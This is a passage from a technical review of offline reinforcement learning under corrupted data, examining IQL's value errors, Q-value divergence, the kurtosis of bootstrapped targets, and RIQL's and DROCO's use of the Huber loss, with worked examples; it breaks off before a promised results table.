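The next-state bound is closely related to the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model of the environment affect its values. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its usual form, for rewards between 0 and 1, as

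ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

In this formula, ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the total absolute difference between the true and assumed next-state probabilities. Moving a fraction c of the probability from some states to others adds 2c to this total, because c is counted both where it is removed and where it is added. This reproduces the bound above.

Lobel and Parr show that this form is much too pessimistic when errors are common. It allows the model to misplace a further c of the probability at every step, so the misplaced total soon exceeds 100%. They instead track the probability that remains correctly placed, which is at least (1 − c)^t after t steps. For corrupted next states and R = 1, the maximum error becomes

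1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − c))

With γ = 0.99 and one wrong record in a thousand, the new bound is 9.0 and the older one is 9.9. At the 30% rate of the main experiments, the older bound is 2,970, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100. The new bound is about 97 for wrong next states, and the corresponding bound for wrong rewards is 30.

A constructed example with two states reaches the limit. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives none. In the wrong model, the first state leads to the second with probability c. The learner therefore values the first state as if the discount factor were γ(1 − c) instead of γ. At 30% corruption, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.693, and the value of the first state falls from 100 to about 3.

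A value error does not always make the policy worse. If every value were too low by the same amount, the advantages would stay the same and IQL would learn the same policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the wrong model loses at most twice the value error when it runs in the real environment. With one wrong record in a thousand, the loss is at most 18 points out of 100.

These are all worst-case bounds for a table of values. They assume that each wrong record swaps the best possible future for the worst, whereas Yang and colleagues' noise often produces a state of similar value. They also assume that the fraction c applies to every state-action pair, which can't hold in continuous data, where most pairs have only one recorded next state. A network can also predict values outside the range from 0 to R/(1 − γ), and then the bounds don't hold.

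Yang and colleagues prove a bound for IQL itself. They measure reward and next-state corruption by the change in the expected target, while corruption of states and actions enters only through a logarithm. The loss in performance due to corruption is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, ζ is the corruption summed over the dataset, N is the number of transitions, and M, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the data cover the policy. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first factor is 20,000. The bound then falls below 100, the largest possible value, only if the average corruption per transition is less than 0.000025. It describes how the loss shrinks as corruption becomes rare, and can't explain how IQL copes with 30% corruption. The proof also starts from the assumption that IQL has already learned the correct optimal values, so it leaves out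 any effect of corruption on V.

### The feedback loop

In practice IQL learns V from the corrupted data too. A wrong target first changes Q(s, a), and V(s) then moves towards the new Q-value. Because V(s) is used in the target for every transition that leads into s, the error spreads backwards to earlier states.

The expectile loss can add its own bias, because at τ = 0.7 it gives more weight to higher Q-values. If all recorded actions in a state are equally good, but corruption raises half of their Q-values by 10 and lowers the other half by 10, the errors average to zero, yet V rises by 4. The squared Q loss can average out such errors before they reach V only if the network smooths over enough similar state-action pairs. Clipped double Q-learning lowers V, and under next-state corruption it can make the values collapse.

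The contraction that keeps this loop stable is guaranteed when values are stored in a table, but not when they come from a function with shared parameters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has one parameter, θ, and estimates the value of state 1 as θ and the value of state 2 as 2θ.

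Suppose θ starts at 1 and γ is 0.99. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is above state 1's estimate of 1, so the update raises θ. Raising θ raises the target almost twice as fast as the estimate, so the gap widens. Training on state 2 lowers θ slightly, because the target of 1.98 is below state 2's estimate of 2, but only 1% of the data comes from state 2. θ therefore grows without limit, even though θ = 0 fits the problem perfectly. More than 96% of the data would have to come from state 2 for the estimates to settle.

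A corrupted next state resembles state 2 in this example. Its value enters a target, but the dataset contains no transition starting there that could correct it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the same danger for unfamiliar actions, whose overestimated values can rise further when the values of neighbouring actions are raised. An online agent can correct an overestimated action by trying it, but even an online agent could not visit a state that exists only because of a recording error.

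Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, measured this loop in neural networks and called it self-excitation. They write the residuals for the whole dataset as a vector u and show that, once training settles into a steady pattern, each update changes it according to

u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, X contains the recorded state-action pairs, and X* pairs each next state with the action the learner selects there. The entries of G measure how strongly an update at one input changes the prediction at another. If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, an update raises the targets faster than the predictions, and the residuals grow.

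The largest eigenvalue predicted divergence well on D4RL tasks. When Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose Q-values eventually passed one million. By comparison, an expert HalfCheetah policy that receives a reward of 12 per step has a value of about 1,200. They also trained a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that training would break down at step 605.

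They traced the large entries of G to extrapolation. In a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, raising the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) raised the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, made this influence fade with distance. It also kept the eigenvalue low and the Q-values stable on a Walker2d dataset.

This analysis also suggests that wrong next states could affect whether the loop amplifies residuals, whereas wrong rewards directly change only the residuals that enter it. Rewards do not appear in A, but next states do, through X*, and moving them away from the data could increase their entries in G. Yue and colleagues did not test this, since they worked with clean data.

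Divergence was also more likely in their setting than in IQL, because they left out the lagging target network and their learner picked the action with the highest estimated value, which tended to lie at the edge of the allowed range. *AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to Adam, the optimiser that IQL uses, and allows the next action to be the recorded one. It proves that small errors die out only if the spectral radius of the update matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below one. Stability still depends on the same kind of matrix, so avoiding unfamiliar actions does not by itself rule out the loop. The proof treats the network's response to updates as fixed, which is at best approximately true late in training.

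Qiao and colleagues checked the criterion with TD3+BC, an offline method that combines value maximisation with imitation. On a Walker2d dataset, the radius stayed below one and the loss stayed bounded. On a dataset of human demonstrations with a robotic hand, the radius rose above one and the values exploded. In ordinary supervised learning, the targets don't depend on the network, so the term that feeds errors back is absent.

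Intact trajectories help control the loop. Yue and colleagues explain that when a dataset contains the transition that follows s', training on it corrects the value of s' directly. They removed much of this protection by keeping only a random sample of the transitions in nine D4RL datasets. With 10% kept, every algorithm they tested did much worse, and with 1% kept, all of them showed diverging values. Adding layer normalisation at 1% raised CQL's total score over the nine datasets from 50 to 300, but it made little difference with complete datasets.

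Smaller samples also contain less information, so the missing successors can't account for the whole drop. The improvement from layer normalisation is stronger evidence that unstable values contributed to it. Next-state corruption at a rate of 0.3 leaves the dataset at full size, but it similarly separates 30% of transitions from the records that would correct their targets.

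## Measuring the tails of the targets

If some corrupted next states produce very wrong values, the bootstrapped targets should have heavier tails than they do with clean data. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained IQL on Hopper and Walker2d for three million steps, using either clean data, data with corrupted rewards, or data with corrupted next states. They collected 2,048 targets and calculated their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution.

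Corrupting the rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets, but corrupting the next states lengthened its tails and raised its kurtosis well above the level for clean or reward-corrupted data. IQL's returns were generally lower where the kurtosis was higher. This is the main direct evidence for the heavy-tail explanation, and its strength depends on what kurtosis can detect.

### What kurtosis picks up

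Suppose 30% of rewards are replaced with uniform draws between −30 and 30, and the true rewards are small enough to ignore. The error is zero in 70% of the targets and uniform in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 9.5 and its kurtosis is 6, so the error alone has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The targets also vary because some states are worth more than others. When two independent quantities X and Y are added, the excess kurtosis of the sum (its kurtosis minus 3) is

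(σ_X⁴ · e_X + σ_Y⁴ · e_Y) / (σ_X² + σ_Y²)²

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations and e_X and e_Y are the excess kurtoses. If the clean targets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the reward noise supplies less than 1% of the total variance, and the kurtosis of the sum is 3.0002. With a standard deviation of 10 instead, it would be about 3.7. The reward noise therefore disappears from the measurement because values are large, even though the noise itself is far from normal.

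Rare large errors have the opposite effect. Suppose 1% of normally distributed targets move by ten standard deviations, equally often up and down. The variance doubles, but the mean fourth power rises from 3 to 109 (in units of the original standard deviation), so the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 27. In a sample of 2,048, about 20 targets would cause this change. Moving just one target by ten standard deviations would raise the kurtosis to about 7, whereas the kurtosis of normal samples this size ordinarily varies by only about 0.1.

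Yang and colleagues, however, corrupted 30% of the transitions. If all of those targets moved by ten standard deviations, the variance would be 31 times as large but the kurtosis would be only 3.3, because large errors would be too common to count as a tail. A marked rise in kurtosis at this corruption rate suggests that many errors are small and a few are very large. That is plausible for next states, because noise matters far more near a fall than elsewhere. Kurtosis is also a poor measure of total damage, because the targets with a kurtosis of 3.3 contain far more error than those with a kurtosis of 27.

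### Targets are not residuals

Yang and colleagues measured the targets, pooled over all sampled states and actions. But the squared loss acts on the residuals, whose distribution can have very different tails.

For example, if 99% of targets are 0 and 1% are 100, their kurtosis is 98. These targets may all be correct, because the states with high targets may really be better. A Q-function that distinguished those states from the rest would have residuals of zero. A wide spread of correct values can also hide errors in individual targets, as it does with the reward noise above.

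Yang and colleagues' theory uses a different quantity from the one they measure. In their analysis of the Huber loss, the noise is the difference between a recorded target and the expected target for the same state and action. In a deterministic simulator, this noise is zero on clean data, so all of it comes from the corruption.

Measured this way, rewards and next states could differ much less. In the example above, the reward noise has a kurtosis of 6. If 30% of next states are wrong and the resulting value errors are normally distributed around zero, the kurtosis of the errors across all transitions is 10, whether the standard deviation of the value errors is 1 or 100. Much of the difference in the pooled targets could therefore come from the size of the errors rather than the shape of their distribution. Large errors are also harmful, but they are a somewhat different explanation from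 heavy tails.

The clean dataset is only a partial control. It contains the same robot's experience before corruption, but each run learns its own V, which changes the spread of the correct part of the targets as well as the errors. Measuring the residuals in each run would come closer to what the loss depends on.

### Cause or effect

By the end of training, V has learned from the corrupted data. Heavy tails in the targets at that point might have caused the poor performance, or a value function that had already failed might have produced them. Clipped double Q-learning can cause such a failure by making IQL's values collapse when next states are corrupted. Both explanations could also be true, because errors in Q and V can feed back into each other.

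Measuring the kurtosis of the targets early in training, before the returns diverge, would help separate these possibilities. So would measuring it for targets computed from the corrupted next states with a V trained on clean data, because any extra tail in those targets would come from the corrupted data alone and not from failed learning.

The link between kurtosis and returns is also based on few cases. With two robots and three kinds of dataset, it mostly reflects a single contrast between next-state corruption and everything else. Next-state corruption can also shift the average target, which alone could lower the returns. HalfCheetah would have been a useful third case, because corrupted next states hurt IQL much less there. If its targets had equally heavy tails, the tails could not explain the lower returns on their own. Yang and colleagues improved results by replacing the squared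 loss with the Huber loss. This is indirect evidence, but it is stronger evidence about causes than the correlation because it comes from changing the algorithm.

Yang and colleagues' performance bound for IQL gives the heavy-tail explanation no extra support, although they argue that the measurement agrees with it because heavy tails would greatly increase the corruption total ζ. The tails of the learned targets do not affect ζ, because its definition uses the worst case over every possible value function between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). In a deterministic simulator, any altered next state adds the maximum amount to ζ, however small the alteration and whatever V the learner has found.

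### Heavy tails in bounded values

In statistics, "heavy-tailed" often refers to distributions whose variance or higher moments are infinite. Yang and colleagues' theory for the Huber loss assumes only that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ν for some ν > 0, so the variance can be infinite if ν is below 1.

The targets in their experiments can't have infinite variance. If rewards are bounded, correct discounted values are bounded too, and a bounded quantity has finite moments of every order. In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) point out that bounded variables are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails shrink at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. A neural network can predict values outside the correct range, but a fixed network applied to a finite dataset still gives a limited number of targets, each of them finite.

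"Heavy-tailed" therefore best describes finite samples here, in which a few targets lie much further out than a normal distribution with the same variance would predict. These targets can still cause problems. If one target in 10,000 is wrong by 300, about 81% of random samples of 2,048 targets would contain no such error, while the rest would contain at least one, which is enough to distort their averages. More data would eventually make the average settle, whereas the sample variance of a truly infinite-variance distribution isn't guaranteed to. But a learner with one record for each state-action pair has far too little data for the average to settle.

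### Errors on clean data are not normal either

*Symmetric Q-learning* (2024) explains that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation with normally distributed errors. Several papers have found that residuals, usually called Bellman errors in this literature, are not normally distributed even in uncorrupted data.

Garg, Hejna and colleagues trained two online algorithms, soft actor-critic and TD3, on simulated robots and recorded the Bellman errors every 5,000 steps for 100,000 steps. With soft actor-critic, the errors were skewed. On the cheetah task, a Gumbel distribution, which has one long tail and a kurtosis of 5.4, fitted them better than a normal distribution. The Gumbel also fitted well on the walker task, but less well on Hopper.

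They attribute the skew to the maximum in Q-learning's target, which favours overestimated actions. For example, if ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) also describes how this process gives zero-mean errors a positive bias and, under certain independence assumptions, makes their distribution approach a Gumbel distribution over repeated updates.

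Those assumptions rarely hold exactly. *Symmetric Q-learning* notes that errors for different state-action pairs are not independent, and that double Q-learning and target networks can also change the distribution. The argument applies even less directly to IQL, whose expectile loss favours high Q-values but which takes no explicit maximum over actions.

Lv and Zhou (2023), in *LLQL*, propose a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and has a kurtosis of 4.2. They reason that the target and the prediction both contain approximately Gumbel errors, and that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is logistic. They tested this on nine clean D4RL datasets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted curve. These are the results for the medium-replay datasets. Lower numbers mean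 a better fit.

| Dataset | Logistic | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| Walker2d | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| Hopper | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.104 |

The logistic distribution fitted best on all nine datasets, but only slightly better than the normal distribution. The normal fitted better than the Gumbel on seven of the nine, so the skew that Garg, Hejna and colleagues found in online reinforcement learning does not seem to carry over reliably to offline data.

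Neither set of results provides much evidence about extreme errors. Garg, Hejna and colleagues clipped the errors before plotting them, to stop large outliers from dominating the fit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is also insensitive to outliers, since moving 1% of the values changes it by at most 0.01, however far they move. The same change can raise kurtosis from 3 to 27. A distribution could therefore look almost logistic on this test and still have the rare extremes that matter for the heavy-tail explanation.

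Lv and Zhou also report that the kurtosis of the errors increases during training, and give a clean online task as an example. If it does increase, a high kurtosis after three million steps could partly reflect the length of training. But their theory does not predict this increase, because every logistic distribution has a kurtosis of 4.2. It predicts only that the distribution narrows as the scale of the errors shrinks.

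Heavy tails can also appear elsewhere in clean training. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-Tailed Gradients* (Saurabh Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021), which Yang and colleagues cite, studies them in the gradients of an online algorithm. Those gradients are a different quantity from IQL's targets, so the paper is more a precedent for the method of measurement than evidence about corrupted next states.

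These findings make 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, a poor baseline for deciding whether corruption has affected the errors. A kurtosis of 4 or 5 could be typical of healthy training, and IQL performs well on clean data despite using a squared loss. The informative comparison in Yang and colleagues' experiment is therefore between the kurtosis on corrupted data and the kurtosis on clean data.

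### Heavy tails in the policy

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* extends the measurement from the targets to the policy. The researchers trained IQL and RIQL for two million steps on Hopper's medium-replay data, randomly corrupting each entry in turn, and calculated the kurtosis of the policy from 5,000 samples. For IQL on clean data, the excess kurtosis was about 0.3, or about 3.3 on the scale used for the targets.

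The policy's kurtosis rose whichever entry of the transition was corrupted, and corrupted rewards had an especially strong effect. The RIQL policies had heavier tails than the IQL policies, even though RIQL's Huber loss is meant to limit the influence of heavy-tailed targets.

The paper's explanation is that the policy inherits heavy tails from the targets through advantage-weighted imitation. This doesn't fit the results for rewards very well, because in Yang and colleagues' experiment corrupted rewards barely changed the kurtosis of the targets but strongly affected the policy. Another possible explanation is the exponential in the policy loss, which can turn even moderate errors in the advantages into a very large influence for a few actions. Reward noise could cause such errors without visibly changing the pooled targets.

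The policy measurement also has a pooling problem. The researchers use Gaussian and deterministic policies, and actions drawn from a Gaussian policy in a single state have an excess kurtosis of 0, however badly the policy was trained. The higher values therefore presumably come from combining actions across many states. They may show that the policy behaves very differently in a few states, not that it occasionally picks a strange action in an ordinary one.

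Heavy tails in the policy seem to matter little for the offline scores. During offline evaluation, the agent takes the most probable action in each state, so it never tries unlikely ones. In the paper's runs on Hopper, IQL scored 93.4 with corrupted actions and 75.8 with corrupted states, but only 0.8 with corrupted next states. The policy's kurtosis rose in all three cases, so it cannot explain why corrupting next states did so much more harm.

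The researchers are mainly concerned with what happens when the agent continues learning online and samples its actions. In a small maze, they added random noise to half of the recorded states, and the resulting IQL policy took longer routes while exploring. On the three simulated robots, RIQL's average score fell from 58.4 to 54.9 after online training. They attribute this decline to inefficient exploration by heavy-tailed policies, but they also corrupted half of the new online data, which could have lowered the scores by itself.

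## Squared loss and Huber loss on heavy-tailed targets

IQL trains Q(s, a) with squared loss. A residual x adds x² to the loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to x is 2x. A residual of 300 therefore adds 90,000 times as much to the loss as a residual of 1, and its derivative is 300 times as large.

Squared loss is minimized when the residuals add up to zero, which happens when the prediction equals the mean of the targets. If one of n targets moves by D, the mean moves by D/n. An outlier's effect on the prediction is therefore proportional to D, not D², but it has no upper limit, so one sufficiently wrong target can outweigh any number of correct ones.

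The same problem can arise within a single training batch. Yang and colleagues use batches of 256 transitions. Suppose all 256 share one prediction, 255 correct targets lie 1 above it, and one corrupted target lies 300 below it. The residuals add up to −45, so the update lowers the prediction even though every correct target is above it.

In this example, the transitions share a prediction. A network flexible enough to fit each transition separately would eventually fit every target, including the wrong ones, whichever loss it was trained with. A robust loss helps only where the network makes similar predictions for similar transitions, so that correct transitions can outweigh a corrupted one.

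### The Huber loss

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise between squared and absolute error in 1964. RIQL uses it to train the Q-functions, in this form:

ℓ(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ

ℓ(x) = |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The two pieces meet smoothly at the threshold δ, where both have value δ/2 and slope 1. The derivative is x/δ for small residuals and +1 or −1 for large ones. With δ = 1, a residual of 0.5 pulls with strength 0.5, while residuals of 10 and 300 both pull with strength 1. In the batch above, the 255 correct targets now pull upwards with a total strength of 255 and the corrupted one pulls downwards with strength 1, so the prediction rises.

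Apart from the constant factor 1/δ, this derivative is the residual clipped to the interval from −δ to δ. Training with the Huber loss is therefore like training with squared loss after clipping each transition's residual separately. Ordinary gradient clipping instead shortens the gradient of the whole batch when it is too long. In the example, it would shrink the step in the wrong direction but not reverse it.

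DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2015, clipped the residual in each update to between −1 and 1, which is equivalent to using a Huber loss with δ = 1. An implementation has to clip the residual in the gradient, not inside the squared loss. If it clips before differentiating, the loss has zero derivative for every residual beyond the limit, so the learner ignores those transitions, including correct ones it has not yet learned.

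The Huber loss became common in later work on DQN, though not because of corrupted data. Yang and colleagues note that Ceron and Castro (2021) found no advantage for the Huber loss over squared loss on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

RIQL's equations imply two limitations. The Huber loss caps the residual's contribution to a parameter update, but not how strongly the parameter affects the prediction, which also scales the update. RIQL also keeps the squared expectile loss for V, so an error in the Q-values still affects V in proportion to its size.

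### An example with 30% wrong targets

Suppose many records share one state-action pair whose correct target is 0, but 30% of the recorded targets are −100. Minimizing squared loss gives the mean, −30.

With the Huber loss and δ = 1, the answer q lies just below zero. The correct targets are within the threshold and pull upwards with a strength of −q each, while the wrong ones are far outside it and pull downwards with a strength of 1 each. The two sides balance when

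0.7 · (−q) = 0.3, so q = −0.43

The distance of the wrong targets no longer affects the Huber estimate. Moving them from −100 to −1,000 would change the mean from −30 to −300 but leave the Huber estimate at −0.43. If a fraction c of the targets lies far away on one side and the rest agree, the estimate is off by δc/(1 − c). This holds only while the wrong targets are a minority; if 60% of the targets were −100, the Huber estimate would be about −99.3.

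The remaining bias can still build up because each target depends on other estimates. If every backup (one application of the bootstrapped target) lowers the value by a further 0.43, the total error approaches −0.43/(1 − γ), or about −43 at γ = 0.99. The corresponding error for squared loss is −3,000, assuming that the wrong targets stay 100 below the correct ones however far the values fall. Bounded values would not allow this.

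The earlier two-state example stays within such bounds. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and has a true value of 100, but 30% of its recorded transitions wrongly lead to a second state with a value of 0. The table gives the fitted value in both examples, calculated here as an illustration.

| Loss | One regression (correct answer 0) | Two-state problem (correct answer 100) |
|---|---|---|
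| Squared | −30 | 3.3 |
| Huber, δ = 30 | −12.9 | 3.3 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | −1.3 | 3.3 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | −0.43 | 57 |
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | −0.04 | 96 |
| Absolute | 0 | 100 |

A Huber threshold of δ = 3 removes nearly all the error from a single regression but does not improve the long-run value. Each backup adds a reward of 1 and, while the wrong targets are far away, subtracts a bias of 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.3. The value therefore keeps falling until the wrong targets are close enough to count as ordinary residuals, and the Huber loss then gives the same answer as squared loss. The threshold has to be below about 2.3 to help here. A suitable δ depends on the corruption rate and the reward per step, so multiplying all rewards by ten would require multiplying δ by ten.

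These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they assume that all the correct targets are equal. A network that smooths over neighbouring transitions is fitted to correct targets that differ. If they follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and 30% of all targets are still −100, a Huber loss with δ = 1 gives an estimate of about −5.7 instead of −0.43. The wrong targets shift the median by a distance that depends on the spread of the correct ones. With δ = 1 the estimate is already close to that shifted median, so lowering δ further would not help.

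When wrong targets are too high as often as they are too low, the advantage of the Huber loss is lower variance. Suppose 15% of targets are +100, 15% are −100 and the rest are 0. Minimizing either loss gives the correct value, 0, on average. With 100 records, the mean, which minimizes squared loss, is typically off by about 5.5, while the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is off by about 0.08.

### What the theory guarantees

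Yang and colleagues support their choice of loss with a result on its accuracy, Lemma 5 in their paper. They hold V fixed and write each recorded target as its correct expected value plus noise:

r + γV(s') = r(s, a) + γE[V(s̃)] + ε

Here s̃ is a next state drawn from the true dynamics, and ε now stands for the noise in the target, not the corruption scale. The noise must have a mean of zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ν for some ν > 0. The lemma then bounds the largest error of the fitted Q-function over all state-action pairs by a constant times

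N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2))

where N is the number of transitions. If the noise has a finite variance (ν = 1), the bound shrinks as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. At ν = 0.5, halving it takes eight times as much data, and at ν = 0.1 about 2,000 times as much.

The result is most useful when the variance is infinite, because the mean then has no comparable guarantee. In the simulated robot tasks, however, the variance is finite, so the mean also has an error of order N^(−1/2), and the rate alone gives no reason to prefer the Huber loss. Very large errors can still be much rarer with a well-chosen Huber estimator than with the mean, which matters when samples are small.

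The lemma applies to RIQL only as far as its assumptions hold. As printed, it requires the noise to have zero mean given s, a and s'. But s' determines V(s'), so with a fixed reward function nothing random remains, and the noise would have to be zero for every transition. The proof needs only a zero mean given s and a, so conditioning on s' is evidently a slip.

Even the weaker condition fails under the adversarial attack because the attack's errors are mostly negative. It can also fail under random noise where V is curved. In the 30% example, the noise has a mean of −30.

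In that example, if 30% of the real outcomes were worth −100, the correct expected target would be −30, and the Huber estimate of −0.43 would be badly wrong. If those outcomes are recording errors, the correct target is 0 and the estimate is nearly right. The targets are identical in both cases, so a loss computed only from the targets cannot distinguish the cases. Lemma 5 covers the case in which extreme targets are genuine and the learner must eventually take full account of them. When extreme targets come from corrupted next states, the learner should ignore them instead.

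The choice of δ reflects the same conflict. The rate in the proof comes from a theorem by Sun, Zhou and Fan on adaptive Huber regression, which requires a "proper" δ. Clipping the noise at δ introduces a bias of up to roughly E|ε|^(1+ν)/δ^ν, which disappears only if δ grows with the sample. With finite variance, δ has to grow in proportion to √N. For 100,000 records of a single quantity, the threshold could be around 316 standard deviations, which would hardly ever clip anything. RIQL instead uses a fixed threshold, which Yang and colleagues choose from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3. A fixed threshold suits contaminated data better, but the lemma does not guarantee that the estimate will then converge to the expected target.

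The proof also treats Q as a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. The bound covers the worst entry, including entries for pairs that never occur in the dataset, whose values cannot be estimated with any loss. For a pair that occurs only once, as most do in continuous data, the Huber estimate is the recorded target, so any benefit must come from the network's smoothing, which the proof does not model.

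The lemma describes a single regression with V held fixed, but during training V changes in response to the fitted Q-values. Yang and colleagues argue that with unlimited data the Huber loss recovers the correct expected targets, so IQL's original convergence argument still applies. This argument also requires the noise to have zero mean. Otherwise, more data makes the estimate more precise but not correct.

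Theory that allows arbitrary corruption gives weaker guarantees. Yang and colleagues compare their work with that of Zhang and colleagues (2022), who let an attacker change a fraction c of the records in any way. Zhang and colleagues use a regression method designed for such contamination, and the resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order √c, ignoring other factors. Collecting more data does not close this gap if the share of corrupted records stays the same.

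### Conflicting definitions of δ

Software libraries scale the Huber loss in different ways. PyTorch's *HuberLoss* is x²/2 up to the threshold δ and δ(|x| − δ/2) beyond it. This is δ times the loss in RIQL's equation, so its maximum derivative is δ instead of 1. RIQL's version matches PyTorch's *SmoothL1Loss*. The two PyTorch functions are identical when δ = 1.

The extra factor does not move the minimum. It also has almost no effect on training when the Huber loss is the only loss and the optimiser is Adam, which divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size. The factor does matter when a program adds the Huber loss to another loss. With δ = 30, switching from PyTorch's version to RIQL's would divide the Huber term's weight by 30.

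A more serious conflict is between the RIQL paper's equation and its appendix. Under the equation, a small δ makes the loss almost linear everywhere, like absolute error, and a large δ makes it quadratic over a wide range, like squared loss. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues describe the reverse. They write that the loss becomes similar to squared loss as δ approaches 0 and to absolute loss as δ increases.

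Their experiments fit the appendix better than the equation. With all four entries corrupted on Hopper and Walker2d, δ = 0.1 performed most like ordinary IQL, δ = 1 was generally the best or close to it, and δ = 3 did slightly worse. With only states or only actions corrupted, δ = 0.1 was usually the best setting. This agrees with their separate finding that the Huber loss helps less against those two corruptions if δ = 0.1 means nearly squared loss, but is hard to reconcile with it if δ = 0.1 means nearly absolute loss.

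One possible explanation is that the code uses a parameter σ and puts the threshold at 1/σ², as some implementations of the smooth L1 loss do. The settings 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 would then correspond to thresholds of 100, 4, 1 and 0.11. The instructions in Yang and colleagues' code repository explain how to set the corruption rate and scale but do not define δ. Anyone copying the published settings into another library should first check the loss function in the training script, RIQL.py.

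The ambiguity hardly affects the main results for corrupted next states, because δ = 1 gives a threshold of 1 under either reading. Yang and colleagues used δ = 1 in five of the six robot experiments with that corruption and δ = 3 in the other, HalfCheetah with random noise.

The name "IQL" can also be misleading in comparisons of losses. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, implements IQL with the smooth L1 loss as the default for the value function. A researcher who uses that version as the squared-loss baseline would be comparing one robust loss with another.

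### Tests on corrupted next states

Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's squared Q loss with the Huber loss and trained both versions on data with corrupted next states. The Huber version performed much better, though they show the scores only in a chart.

Because only the loss changed, this is good evidence that squared loss contributes to the damage from wrong next states. It is weaker evidence that heavy tails are the reason, because large errors on one side are enough for the Huber loss to help, even without a heavy tail. In the example with 30% of targets at −100, the kurtosis is only about 1.8, below the 3 of a normal distribution, yet the Huber loss reduces the error from 30 to 0.43.

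Yang and colleagues found that the Huber loss was also useful against corrupted rewards, although reward corruption had barely changed the distribution of the targets. The loss acts on the residuals, where reward noise can be more prominent.

The comparison doesn't show how the Huber loss helped. It may have kept wrong targets from distorting the Q-values, as in the example. It may also have slowed the collapse that clipped double Q-learning can cause in IQL when next states are wrong, since capping the residual limits how strongly a very low target can pull the Q-values down. To separate these effects, one could repeat the comparison with a single Q-function and record the residuals throughout training.

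### Data from a robot with different dynamics

DROCO, a method by Qiao and colleagues, provides a second comparison. It is designed for cross-domain offline reinforcement learning, which combines a small dataset from the robot of interest (the target domain) with a much larger one from an altered robot with different dynamics (the source domain). In their experiments, the target dataset is 10% of a standard D4RL dataset, and the source dataset contains about a million transitions.

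The alterations are physical. In one version of HalfCheetah, the back thigh joint can turn through only 1% of its normal range. Other versions change the size of a robot's head, thighs or legs. The recorded next states are accurate for the altered robot but often wrong for the original one. Unlike the random noise in the RIQL experiments, these errors are systematic, and any transition in the source data may contain one.

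DROCO first trains seven models of the original robot's dynamics on the small dataset. For each source transition, these models predict where the original robot would have ended up, and DROCO lowers the target according to the lowest value among the predicted states. Writing V_min for that value, the target is

r + γ[V(s') − β(V(s') − V_min)]

With β = 1, the lowest predicted value replaces V(s') entirely. A smaller β makes the correction milder. The predictions can be poor because the models learn from a small dataset, and taking the minimum favours values that are too low. Qiao and colleagues therefore use the Huber loss for source transitions and keep squared loss for transitions from the original robot.

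Qiao and colleagues tested the choice of Huber loss by replacing it with squared loss on eight medium-expert datasets, covering four robots with two kinds of alteration each. The Huber loss generally scored higher, though squared loss was slightly ahead on two datasets, HalfCheetah with an altered body and Walker2d with a restricted joint. The policies trained with the Huber loss were also more robust to changes in the dynamics during testing.

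The result supports using the Huber loss when next states are unreliable. However, the errors in DROCO's targets come from the altered robot, the learned models, and taking the minimum, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes. Qiao and colleagues also did not measure the tails of the targets.

The two methods also use very different thresholds. DROCO uses PyTorch's form of the loss, and Qiao and colleagues tried thresholds of 5, 10, 30 and 50, of which 5 often performed poorly. Their final settings for 32 combinations of robot, alteration and data quality use 30 in fifteen cases, 50 in ten and 10 in seven. They suggest that larger thresholds work better because squared loss makes training more stable.

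With a threshold of 30, most ordinary residuals remain in the quadratic part, and the loss limits the influence of only the most extreme ones. In the two-state example, such a threshold would give no protection. But DROCO has other safeguards. Half of every batch comes from the original robot and has correct next states. DROCO also corrects the source targets before computing the loss, so the Huber loss handles only the errors that remain.

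Qiao and colleagues also added noise to the source data, and they credit DROCO's good scores partly to the Huber loss. They used eight HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets. In one test they added noise to 30% of the states, and in another they replaced 30% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. The table below shows the average scores. The first row is calculated from their results for the same datasets before they added noise.

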